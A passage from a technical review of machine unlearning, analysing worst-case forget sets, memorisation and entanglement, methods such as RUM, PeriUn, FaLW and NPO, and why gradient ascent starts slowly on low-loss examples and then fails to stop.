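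Unlearning with random labels over-forgot the set chosen using that method. The attacker judged 98.4% of the images unseen, against 0.16% for the retrained model. If the search found examples that a particular method fails to remove, the method should have under-forgotten them. The outer problem never compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it doesn't distinguish images whose influence is hard to remove from images that any model would classify correctly.

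### Harder datasets, whole classes and image prompts

The optimised sets stand out even more on harder datasets. With a 10% forget set, the retrained model's error fell from 25.1% to 0.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.4% to 0.78% on Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning's average gap shrank from 10.28 to 4.85 points on CIFAR-100 and from 15.80 to 2.50 on Tiny-ImageNet, while SalUn's gap grew from 8.92 to 35.38 on CIFAR-100 and from 11.13 to 16.77 on Tiny-ImageNet.

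The researchers also applied the search to ImageNet classes, selecting 100 of the 1,000 and removing 90% of the images in each selected class. The retrained model misclassified 72.9% of the removed images when the classes were chosen at random and 45.9% when the search chose them. The search selected mostly animals and insects, and the model's predictions for these classes had low entropy, meaning that it rarely spread probability across several classes.

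In a test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the model predicted whether a person was blond. Blond hair is much more common among the women in the dataset than among the men, and blond women made up a large part of the optimised set. Photographs of blond women are easy for the model to classify partly because it can use gender as a clue to hair colour. Which examples are typical therefore depends on the shortcuts available in the data.

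The last extension applies the search to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The search picked ten of 100 prompts to unlearn, each combining an object with a painting style, such as a dog in the style of Van Gogh. After unlearning, the model still produced matching pictures for the optimised prompts but not for randomly chosen ones. The evidence is a set of example pictures. Because the goal is to suppress outputs, the experiment doesn't test whether the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

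### Why the remaining images are enough to train on

*Challenging Forgets* tested whether the images left after removing an optimised forget set form a coreset, a subset of the training data that is enough to train a good model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached about the same test accuracy as one trained on subsets chosen with EL2N or with GraNd, a related measure based on the size of each example's gradient early in training. On CIFAR-100, removing 5% or 10% of the images gave slightly better test accuracy than training on the full dataset.

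Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.66% after removing the optimised 10% of training images, compared with 94.38% after removing a random 10%. This difference follows fairly naturally from how the search works. If a model classifies every removed image correctly without having seen it, the original model probably learned little from those images that it couldn't learn from the others. The new model should also classify similar test images correctly. Removing a random 10% takes out some unusual images that nothing else in the data can replace.

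The optimiser found redundant forget sets of up to 34% of CIFAR-10, about 17,000 images. A model retrained without one of these sets made no errors on it. Subsets of these sets were also redundant, which makes sense because removing fewer images leaves more data to learn from. When the researchers kept the size at 34% but mixed optimised and random images, the error fell steadily as the optimised share rose.

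There is therefore no single worst-case set of 1% or 10%. Any 5,000 of those 17,000 images should give a retrained error of about zero, and the possible sets differ only slightly in loss. They may be nearly interchangeable, though all of them differ greatly from random sets.

### Perfect accuracy here, 93.1% in the benchmark

Li and colleagues retrained a model without its 1,000 lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images. It classified 93.1% of those images correctly, barely better than its 92.8% accuracy on ordinary test images. When they left out the optimised sets instead, accuracy on the omitted images was 100%. If both methods select typical images, their results should be much closer.

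Set size can't explain the difference. The benchmark's set is a fifth as large as the optimised 10% set, which should make it easier for a retrained model, and the optimised 1% sets of 500 images also had zero error. A weaker training recipe is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the retrained model in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* had a test accuracy of only 91.5% and still made no errors on the optimised set.

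The selection rule is a more plausible cause. The original model can have a tiny loss on a memorised image, and the lowest-loss rule has no later round that could remove that image from the set. Ties at zero loss could also have filled the set with fairly ordinary images.

The lowest-loss set probably differs from a random sample. After SalUn, the benchmark's attacker classified 15.0% of the random set and 53.2% of the lowest-loss set as unseen. *Challenging Forgets* found a similar but larger difference, from 16.2% to 96.4%. The lowest-loss set may therefore contain many typical images and a minority that the model had memorised.

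Another possible cause is the way the benchmark measured forget accuracy. The retrained model was 90.1% accurate on the random forget set, almost three points (about three standard errors) below its test accuracy. The two should be about equal, since it had trained on neither set of images. If the code still cropped and flipped the training images at random while measuring accuracy, the retrained model would make extra mistakes on the forget set, while the original model could still score 100% because it had trained on such crops. This would also lower the 93.1% figure.

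No study settles which explanation is right. A new study could help by selecting both kinds of set with the same original model, counting the images they share, and scoring them with the same retrained models, with random cropping turned off.

### Later work with optimised sets

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-level search to language models, using datasets that include TOFU, a collection of made-up author profiles. The researchers searched for both the hardest and the easiest examples to unlearn, with five random seeds, and kept the examples that every run selected. They then scored other examples by whether the model processed them more like the easy group or the hard one. Compared with TOFU's usual forget set, hard sets chosen by this score lowered unlearning efficacy by 14.1 points on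 average, and easy sets raised it by 3.3.

Cheng and colleagues describe examples that keep a low loss after unlearning as highly memorised. For CIFAR-10, the memorisation score would imply nearly the opposite, because a model can classify a frog photograph correctly without having trained on it. The description is more reasonable for TOFU, where the author profiles are invented. A model can learn an invented author's birthplace only from the training data, so if it still gives the right birthplace after unlearning, some trace of that data probably remains.

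Later papers also use "hard" for both optimised forget sets and highly memorised examples. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists the two together as challenging, although on CIFAR-10 the search tends to leave out memorised images. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also cites the optimised sets, but agrees with Zhao and colleagues that the more a model has memorised a forget set, the harder that set is to unlearn.

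## Why weakly memorised examples can be the easiest to forget

Zhao and colleagues expect weakly memorised examples to be the easiest to unlearn. If a model would classify a photograph correctly without having trained on it, retraining without the photograph doesn't change the prediction, so an unlearning method has little or nothing to undo. The method has more to undo when the model gets the photograph right only because it trained on it, since the original and retrained models then disagree.

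Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, prove that training on an example can only lower that example's loss, provided that training finds the exact minimum. Let $\ell$ be the example's loss and $T$ the total loss on the rest of the data. The original weights $w_o$ minimise $T + \ell$ and the retrained weights $w_r$ minimise $T$, so

$$T(w_o) + \ell(w_o) \le T(w_r) + \ell(w_r) \quad \text{and} \quad T(w_r) \le T(w_o).$$

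Adding the two inequalities gives $\ell(w_o) \le \ell(w_r)$. Real training is random and stops short of the minimum, so this inequality can fail in a single run.

What unlearning has to undo is the difference $\ell(w_r) - \ell(w_o)$, but the lowest-loss rule selects examples by $\ell(w_o)$ alone.

### Three groups of 3,000 images

To test their argument, Zhao and colleagues estimated the memorisation score of every training image. They then built three forget sets, one from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, one from the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5 and one from the 3,000 with the highest scores. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

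Their main measure is the tug-of-war score (ToW), named after the conflict between forgetting some data and staying accurate on the rest. Write $a_X(f)$ for model $f$'s accuracy on a set $X$, with $S$ the forget set, $R$ the retain set and $T$ now the test set. Then

$$\text{ToW} = \prod_{X \in \{S, R, T\}} \bigl(1 - |a_X(f_u) - a_X(f_r)|\bigr),$$

where $f_u$ is the unlearned model and $f_r$ the retrained one. A perfect match scores 1. A model that is 20 points off on the forget set and 5 points off on the test set scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This is a version of the average criterion, so it doesn't check individual predictions.

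| Method | CIFAR-10: low | CIFAR-10: middle | CIFAR-10: high | CIFAR-100: low | CIFAR-100: middle | CIFAR-100: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing baseline | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.270 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
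| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

Most methods score best on the low-memorisation group, but none clearly beats leaving the original model unchanged there. The retrained CIFAR-10 model misclassified only about 9 of the group's 3,000 images, so unlearning had almost nothing to change. Fine-tuning's score of 0.933 mostly reflects a loss of test accuracy, which was nearly five points below the retrained model's. Its forget accuracy was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's.

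The high group shows what the methods can do when there is something to remove. The retrained model correctly classified only 23.4% of this group on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.231 to 0.760, about 69% of the way to a perfect match. The high scores on the low group therefore don't show that the methods are good at removing traces of typical images.

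The retrained CIFAR-10 model classified 99.7% of the low group correctly, even though its test accuracy was 84%. This adds to the doubts about the lowest-loss set in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the retrained model classified only 93.1% correctly.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, ranking images by the model's average confidence during training instead of by memorisation score. The images with the highest confidence were again the easiest to forget. Ranking by confidence is much closer to the lowest-loss rule than ranking by memorisation score, and the result was the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected.

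Two models can have the same accuracy but make different predictions, so Zhao and colleagues also counted disagreements with the retrained model. They report that the original CIFAR-10 model disagreed with it on 3.6% of images when the forget set was the low group and 7.3% when it was the high group. These percentages must cover far more images than the forget set, because the original model classifies every image in the high group correctly and the retrained model misclassifies more than three-quarters of them. Much of the 3.6% is probably the ordinary disagreement between any two networks trained separately.

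### How relabelling forgets too much

On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random labels did best on the high-memorisation group, where most other methods did worst. Both push the model towards wrong answers, which happens to give roughly the right result on that group because the retrained model also gets most of those images wrong. On the low-memorisation group, the model classified 81.3% of images correctly after SalUn, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. A membership attacker judged 96% of the group unseen after SalUn, compared with 1% for the retrained model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced forget accuracy with the membership score in the tug-of-war formula, SalUn scored 0.054 on this group, while leaving the model unchanged scored 0.973. The optimised forget sets in *Challenging Forgets* exposed the same weakness.

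The cause lies in the gradient of the relabelled loss, which Yu and colleagues derive. Suppose a frog photograph receives the label "truck", and the network gives the two classes probabilities $p_{\text{frog}}$ and $p_{\text{truck}}$. The loss is now $-\log p_{\text{truck}}$, and its slopes with respect to the two logits are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{\text{frog}}} = p_{\text{frog}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{\text{truck}}} = p_{\text{truck}} - 1.$$

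Gradient descent therefore lowers the frog logit and raises the truck logit, and the push on the frog logit is strongest when the network gives "frog" the highest probability. If the original model gives "frog" a probability of 0.999 and a retrained model would give it 0.99, the push is still 0.99 when the network reaches the target. It fades only as the network learns to predict "truck". Training on the retain set opposes the push, but it doesn't provide a stopping point for this photograph.

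Zhao and colleagues suggest that the damage also spreads to similar images. A network represents similar photographs in similar ways, so a step that makes it misclassify one frog as a truck tends to do the same for similar frog photographs. The results for the low CIFAR-10 group give this some support. After unlearning with random labels, the model had 90.6% accuracy on the retain set and 74.4% on the test set, compared with 100% and 84.3% for the retrained model. After SalUn, accuracy on the retain set was still almost 100%, but test accuracy had fallen to 79.2%. SalUn also trains on the retain set with correct labels, which could correct errors on those images without correcting errors on the test images.

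The reverse trend does not appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn scored 0.964 on the low group and 0.538 on the high group. After SalUn, the model still classified 99.9% of the low group correctly, and the attacker judged only 0.8% of it unseen. Zhao and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the tug-of-war score on each set, and for the low group they seem to have found settings at which SalUn changes the model very little. Any method with a small enough step size would have the same effect as doing nothing, but they tried no step size below 0.005 for SalUn. Its poor result on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend partly on the range of step sizes they searched.

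### When the forget and retain sets are mixed together

Zhao and colleagues also report that unlearning gets harder as the forget and retain sets become more entangled in the model's internal representation. They measure this with the list of numbers $\phi_i$ that the network computes for image $i$ just before its final layer. Let $\mu_S$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu$ be the averages of these lists over the forget set, the retain set and all the training data. The entanglement score is

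$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \lVert\phi_j - \mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_S - \mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The score is high when each set is widely spread and the two centres are close together.

To vary entanglement, Zhao and colleagues ranked the images by their distance from the overall centre and took three sets of 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images formed the least entangled set. On CIFAR-10, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. From the least to the most entangled set, the tug-of-war score fell from 0.767 to 0.443 for random labels and from 0.783 to 0.618 for SalUn. It fell much less for fine-tuning, from 0.952 to 0.908, and for SCRUB, from 0.944 to 0.920.

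The score for leaving the model unchanged also fell, from 0.944 to 0.759, even though an unchanged model can't have damaged any neighbours. The sets must therefore differ in how much retraining changes the model's answers. The average memorisation score rose from 0.084 in the least entangled set to 0.390 in the most entangled one, and the retrained model's forget accuracy fell from 95.1% to 77.3%. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of entanglement from that of memorisation, which would require sets with the same memorisation scores but different amounts of entanglement.

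SalUn's results also don't fit the idea that damage spreads to the retain set. Its accuracy on that set rose with entanglement, from 91.4% to almost 100%. SalUn scored badly on the most entangled set because the model got too many forgotten images wrong. It classified 40.7% of them correctly, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model.

If typical images are weakly memorised but also strongly entangled with the retain set, the first factor should make them easier to forget and the second should make them harder. To check this, Zhao and colleagues computed entanglement scores for their memorisation groups. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 21,134 for the low group, 32,786 for the middle group and 14,737 for the high group, all far above the 1,612 of the most entangled set in the other experiment. The low group was strongly entangled by this measure, yet it was the easiest to forget for most methods.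 The high group was the least entangled of the three and the hardest to forget. Zhao and colleagues conclude that memorisation and entanglement are distinct factors.

But scores this high may reveal little about whether an image has close neighbours in the retain set. Consider $n$ images drawn at random, and let $V$ be the average squared distance of a training image from the overall centre. The numerator is then about $2V$. The centre of the random sample lies at a squared distance of about $V/n$ from the overall centre, so the denominator is about $V/2n$ and the score about

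$$\frac{2V}{V/2n} = 4n.$$

For 3,000 images that is 12,000. All three memorisation groups score somewhat higher, which mainly means that each is spread around the overall centre at least as evenly as a random sample. A lowest-loss set drawn largely from a few uniform classes could score much lower, even if every image in it had dozens of near-copies in the retain set.

Lowest-loss images are therefore probably weakly memorised, and many probably have close neighbours in the retain set. However, these experiments measured neither property on a set chosen by final loss. To test the second property directly, one could count how many of each forgotten image's nearest neighbours are retained images with the same label.

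### Splitting the forget set by memorisation

A real deletion request will usually mix typical and unusual images. Zhao and colleagues propose the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM), which sorts the forget set into groups and unlearns them one after another, with a method suited to each. In their test, the forget set contained the 1,000 images with the lowest memorisation scores, the 1,000 closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. On CIFAR-10, RUM leaves the low group alone, unlearns the middle group by fine-tuning, and then uses SalUn on the high group. This combination scored 0.965, against 0.849 for using fine-tuning to unlearn the whole forget set at once.

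Most of the improvement seems to come from the sorting. Fine-tuning on the three sorted groups in turn scored 0.937, while doing the same with three random groups scored 0.712, so working in stages does not help by itself. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.937 and RUM's 0.965 overlap, so it is unclear how much RUM gains from leaving the low group alone and changing methods. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for all three groups, so RUM didn't leave any group alone. Sorting raised the score there from 0.861 to 0.921.

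Although RUM leaves the low group alone, it keeps those images out of the retain set, so the later stages train the model without them. Any forgetting caused by further training on other data still happens.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings at every stage to match the accuracy of a retrained model, but a company with a real deletion request wouldn't have that model. Memorisation scores are also slow to compute, so Zhao and Triantafillou sorted by average training confidence instead. Fine-tuning's score on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.813 to 0.863, though the confidence intervals again overlapped. But when Zhao and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images by confidence, SalUn's score fell from 0.859 to 0.737.

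### Unlearning only the uncertain images

PeriUn, short for "peripheral unlearning", needs only the finished model. Yoo, Han and colleagues (*PeriUn*, 2026) compared original and retrained models on random forget sets of 3,000 images. When the original model was very confident about an image, the retrained model usually made the same prediction. Most of the images that the retrained model got wrong were low-confidence ones, which lay near the edges of their classes in the network's internal representation.

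PeriUn ranks the forget set by the original model's highest class probability and passes only the least confident fraction, $\alpha$, to an ordinary unlearning method. When the model's answer is correct, a higher probability means a lower loss, so PeriUn skips the kind of image that the lowest-loss rule selects as the worst case. Ties at zero loss can spoil a lowest-loss set, but they matter much less here because they occur among the images that PeriUn skips.

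Yoo and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. The table gives tug-of-war scores for SalUn alone and with the best of these values.

| Dataset and network | Retrained model's error on the forget set (%) | Best $\alpha$ (%) | SalUn | SalUn with PeriUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 30 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
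| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 35.8 | 50 | 0.894 | 0.976 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40.1 | 50 | 0.740 | 0.961 |

In every row, the best $\alpha$ is the smallest tested value above the retrained model's error rate. This makes sense if SalUn turns most of the images it receives into errors and leaves the others correct. It also suggests a way to choose $\alpha$ without retraining, because the retrained model's error rate on a random forget set should be about the same as the current model's error rate on the test set. A poor choice of $\alpha$ can be worse than not using PeriUn. On CIFAR-100, an $\alpha$ of 10% lowered the score from 0.946 to 0.841.

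PeriUn helped random labels even more, raising the score on CIFAR-100 from 0.593 to 0.957. It changed the score of plain gradient ascent by less than 0.002 in all four settings. The contrast fits the explanation above, since relabelling pushes hardest on images the model classifies confidently. But any aggressive method also changes the model less when it unlearns fewer images. Varying $\alpha$ changes both the number of images the method receives and how uncertain the model is about them, so a random selection of the same size would be a useful control.

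*Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) estimates each image's distance from the decision boundary in two ways, and neither estimate visibly correlates with how hard the image is to unlearn. This is consistent with the finding that retraining mostly changes low-confidence predictions, but it suggests that confidence is more useful here than distance from the boundary.

Relying on final confidence creates a more serious problem. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled as a truck and the original model gives that label a 99.9% probability, PeriUn will skip the photograph, although no retrained model would repeat the error. RUM would put the same photograph in the high-memorisation group and unlearn it.

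*UPCORE* (2025), a method for language models, makes the opposite selection. It drops the examples whose internal representations are outliers within the forget set, then unlearns the rest. *UPCORE* argues that outliers make the forget set more varied, so unlearning them harms the model's performance on unrelated data. Dropping them makes some sense when the aim is to suppress a topic, but for a deletion request it could mean ignoring the examples that influenced the model most.

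### Adjusting the pressure on each image

FaLW changes how strongly the method acts on each image as unlearning proceeds, instead of excluding images. Yu and colleagues developed it for unbalanced deletion requests, such as when someone closes a shopping account and their data is concentrated in a few product categories. To simulate such requests, they make the number of forgotten images in the $k$-th most common class proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means less balance.

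As the imbalance grew, SalUn tended to under-forget classes with many images in the forget set and over-forget classes with few. "Common" and "rare" describe classes in the forget set, since every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of images. When a request removes most of a class, the retrained model has few examples left to learn it from, so it misclassifies the removed images however typical they are. With 30% of CIFAR-100 in the forget set, the retrained model's accuracy on that set fell from 59.1% when it was balanced to 1.8% at $\gamma = 2$. At that setting the formula would take about 9,200 images from the most common class, but each class has only 500 training images, so the experiment must come close to deleting whole classes.

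FaLW estimates a target from images of the same class that the model has never trained on. Suppose the current model gives those images' correct class an average probability of $\mu_c$, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For a forgotten image with probability $p_i$, FaLW computes

$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = 1 + \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\bigl(\tanh |z_i|\bigr)^{1/B_i}.$$

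The weight multiplies the image's term in the unlearning loss. It approaches 2 when the model is much more confident on the image than on unseen images. It approaches 0 when the model is much less confident, which nearly stops further forgetting of that image. The factor $B_i$ is larger for classes with few images in the forget set, so their weights change more sharply with the difference in confidence.

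On CIFAR-100, FaLW reduced SalUn's average gap to retraining from 1.55 to 0.68 points for balanced forget sets, from 2.04 to 0.93 at $\gamma = 1$ and from 2.29 to 1.30 at $\gamma = 2$. It didn't remove the imbalance between classes. At $\gamma = 2$, accuracy on the rarest classes was still 13 points below the retrained model's, compared with 19 points without $B_i$.

The class average is a poor target for a very typical image. Suppose a model gives unseen frog images an average probability of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and would give one particularly clear frog image 0.999 whether or not it had trained on it. For that image, $z_i$ is about 0.5, and with $B_i = 1$ the weight is about 1.46. FaLW would treat the image as under-forgotten and push harder, even though the prediction already matches what the model would give without training on it. This error is most likely for low-loss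 images. FaLW limits the damage by reducing the weight once the probability falls below 0.9, but by then the model has over-forgotten the image.

### What remains of an untouched photograph

Training on a weakly memorised image can make models reliably more confident about it without changing their answers, so doing nothing to unlearn the image may still fail the per-example criterion. The tests of RUM and PeriUn use accuracy and basic membership attacks, which can easily miss such differences in confidence.

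PeriUn's membership results suggest the same. On CIFAR-100, the attacker judged 46.1% of the forget set unseen for the retrained model, 91.8% after SalUn and 33.8% after SalUn with PeriUn. In all four settings, the percentage was above the retrained model's after SalUn alone and below it once PeriUn was added, as one would expect if some of the skipped images still looked like training data.

Sepahvand and colleagues give a condition under which an example needs no work. In their theory of noisy fine-tuning, the number of steps $k$ that is enough to bring the Rényi divergence from retraining below a tolerance $\delta$ satisfies

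$$k \ge A \ln\left(\frac{B\,P + C\,\varepsilon_1}{\delta - \varepsilon_2}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the example's privacy loss, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ reflect how far the original training was from reaching a stable distribution. The bound allows zero steps only if the fraction is at most 1. For an example with a small privacy loss, it can therefore allow zero steps under a loose tolerance but not under a strict one. The bound gives a sufficient number of steps, so it can't prove that a particular image needs any fine-tuning.

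A system can be designed to guarantee unlearning of some examples without any update. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), the learning algorithm picks a small core set from the training data, and the system stores and uses only that set. The guarantee covers examples outside the core set, provided that the selection rule would still pick the same core set after deletions. An ordinary neural network has no such guarantee because every training image contributed to its weights.

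An image that passes a strict test may fail it after other images are removed from the training data. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports an experiment on ten "safe" CIFAR-10 images, on which a membership attack did little better than guessing. For each one, the researchers removed 25 other training images, chosen for their effect on it, and trained new models. The attack's average advantage rose from 0.02 to 0.14, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.22 for some images. For images with duplicates in the training data, removing just one or two duplicates raised the attack's advantage by 0.42 on average.

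If a company doesn't unlearn a typical photograph because twenty similar ones hide its influence, later deletion requests could remove some of those twenty and reveal that influence. The company would have to test the photograph again after each request, which would mean keeping a copy of a photograph that somebody had asked it to delete.

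## Why gradient ascent starts slowly on low-loss examples

The MUBox benchmark hypothesised that gradient-based methods would struggle with low-loss images because these images have gradients close to zero. With plain gradient ascent, the small gradients do make the loss of a confidently predicted image rise extremely slowly at first. But the delay depends heavily on the optimiser and the step size, and it does little harm if the image's prediction shouldn't change much.

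### How the gradient shrinks with the loss

Let $p$ be the list of class probabilities and $e_y$ the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_y.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $-(1 - p_y)$, and the slopes for the other classes add up to $1 - p_y$. All of them approach zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Since $p_y = e^{-\ell}$, $1 - p_y$ is almost equal to the loss when the loss is small. The slope for the correct class is therefore about a hundredth as large for an image with a loss of 0.0001 as for one with a loss of 0.01.

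The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $J^\top (p - e_y)$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Some images have larger values in $J$ than others, but those values would have to be a hundred times larger to make up for a loss a hundred times smaller.

Two classes are enough to show how long the delay lasts. The margin $m$ is now just the correct logit minus the other one, and the model changes its answer at $m = 0$. Let $\kappa$ be the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights, which measures how sensitive the margin is to a training step. If $\kappa$ stays fixed and the steps are very small, ascent lowers the margin at the rate

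$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{\kappa}{1 + e^m},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Starting from a margin $m_0$, the time to reach $m = 0$ is

$$\frac{m_0 + e^{m_0} - 1}{\kappa}.$$

With a starting loss of 0.01, the margin is 4.6 and ascent takes about $103/\kappa$. With a starting loss of 0.0001, the margin is 9.2 and ascent takes about $10{,}008/\kappa$. The margin only doubles, but ascent takes 97 times as long, and half of that time is spent raising the loss from 0.0001 to 0.0002. From a margin of 16.6, where 32-bit code starts to compute a loss of exactly zero, ascent would take about 16 million$/\kappa$.

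This calculation illustrates the delay but doesn't model a ResNet-18. In a real network, $\kappa$ differs between images and changes with the weights. The calculation also follows only one image and leaves out the retain set. Still, the time grows exponentially with the margin, so moderate changes in $\kappa$ wouldn't remove the delay.

In a mixed batch, the low-loss images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.5 has a loss slope of magnitude 0.5 on the correct logit, and one with a probability of 0.9999 has a slope of magnitude 0.0001. If both logits are equally sensitive to the weights, the first image contributes as much as 5,000 images like the second whose gradients all point the same way. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and contribute much less. When the method divides by the batch size, the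 low-loss images still count toward it, so they shrink the other images' contribution to the step. This may partly explain why Naderloui and colleagues found vulnerable images harder to unlearn when the forget set also contained protected ones.

### Optimisers that ignore the size of the gradient

The delay comes from using plain gradient steps, whose length is proportional to the gradient. SignSGD's step size does not depend on the gradient's size. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If all the gradients shrink a hundredfold, so does the divisor, and the step stays about the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that AdamW, a variant of Adam, is scale-invariant in practice.

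In the two-class example, a normalised step lowers the margin at a roughly constant speed. The time to reach $m = 0$ is then proportional to the starting margin, which is 4.6 for the image with a loss of 0.01 and 9.2 for the image with a loss of 0.0001. The second image therefore takes only twice as long as the first, compared with 97 times as long without normalisation.

Normalisation rescales the total gradient, not each image's share of it, so the 5,000-to-1 imbalance in a mixed batch remains. If a method adds the gradients of the forget and retain sets together, as NegGrad+ does, the forget set's share can still be tiny after the optimiser rescales the sum. Normalisation helps most when all the images in the forget set have similarly low losses and the method updates on them separately from the retain set. A lowest-loss forget set meets the first condition by construction.

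Small starting gradients also can't explain the optimised forget sets in *Challenging Forgets*. The search uses signSGD, and each round begins from random weights, when the model isn't yet confident about any image. The selected images reach a low loss during unlearning even though gradient ascent works to raise it throughout. The most likely cause is the images that stay in the training data.

### No natural stopping point

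Once the margin falls below zero, the gradient is large and stays large. In the two-class example, the speed approaches $\kappa$, and raising the loss from the point of misclassification to 10 takes only another $11/\kappa$. For the image that started at a loss of 0.0001, this is about a thousandth of the time it took to reach misclassification. A step size large enough to raise such an image's loss at the start is thousands of times too large by the time the model misclassifies it.

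*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens if ascent continues. As the model becomes confident in some wrong class $j$, the slopes at the logits approach $e_j - e_y$, so they don't shrink to zero. If the loss grows without limit, the logits must too. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its weights by the previous layer's outputs, so either the weights or those outputs must also grow without limit. If the outputs do, the last layer's gradient does too, at least at some steps. A further theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

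The theorems cover pure ascent, but the experiments show similar growth when a method also trains on the retain set. Garg and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU from the language model Phi-1.5 using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Over 1,000 iterations, the gradient norm reached about 100,000. When they passed the added weights through a sine function, which bounds each one, the norm stayed between 10 and 100.

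They measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's behaviour with a retrained model's. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference. Forget quality rose from about $10^{-15}$ with ordinary LoRA to 0.94 with the sine function, while the model's usefulness on other questions recovered from 0.28 to its original 0.52. Another method, ME+GD, reached a forget quality of 0.79 with ordinary LoRA, so bounding the weights isn't the only remedy.

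Zhang and colleagues described the problem a year earlier as "catastrophic collapse". Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B soon reduced the model's usefulness to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. When they unlearned 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. The best stopping point varied unpredictably from case to case. These runs used AdamW, so a slow start was unlikely to be the main difficulty.

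They also proved how fast the drift is for logistic regression, a one-layer model with two classes, when the forgotten inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Under ascent, the model's outputs move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps. This is consistent with a slow start because the constant that multiplies the number of steps depends on a lower bound on the initial $1 - p_y$, which the proof requires. For a very confident model, the constant is very small.

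Negative preference optimisation (NPO), their remedy, multiplies each example's ascent gradient by

$$W = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_o^\beta},$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the recorded answer, $p_o$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive setting. $W$ falls towards zero as the model unlearns the example, and the drift becomes logarithmic in the number of steps. At the start, however, $p = p_o$ and $W = 1$, so NPO's first step is identical to ordinary ascent and just as small on a low-loss example.

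NPO also slows down too late for a typical photograph. With $\beta = 1$ and an original probability of 0.9999, $W$ is still 0.67 when the probability has fallen to 0.5. If a retrained model would give the photograph a probability of 0.999, NPO barely slows before passing that value.

A method that starts slowly and then doesn't stop should sometimes change the model too little and sometimes too much. Plain gradient ascent barely changed the model in Fan and colleagues' experiments and badly damaged it in Cadet and colleagues', though the datasets and settings differed.

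### Separate targets for confident and uncertain images

An unlearning method could account for differences in gradient size within a forget set by treating confident and uncertain images differently. GSUO, the method in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses the original model's confidence to divide the forget set into "normal" images, which have high confidence and small gradients, and "boundary" images, which have low confidence and large gradients.

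Their theory predicts nearly the opposite of the worst-case hypothesis. They argue that the boundary images' gradients dominate a uniform ascent step. These images still end up under-forgotten because the step size must stay small to protect the retain set, and the average direction doesn't suit any single boundary image. The normal images have little influence on the step, but it still affects them, and they end up over-forgotten.

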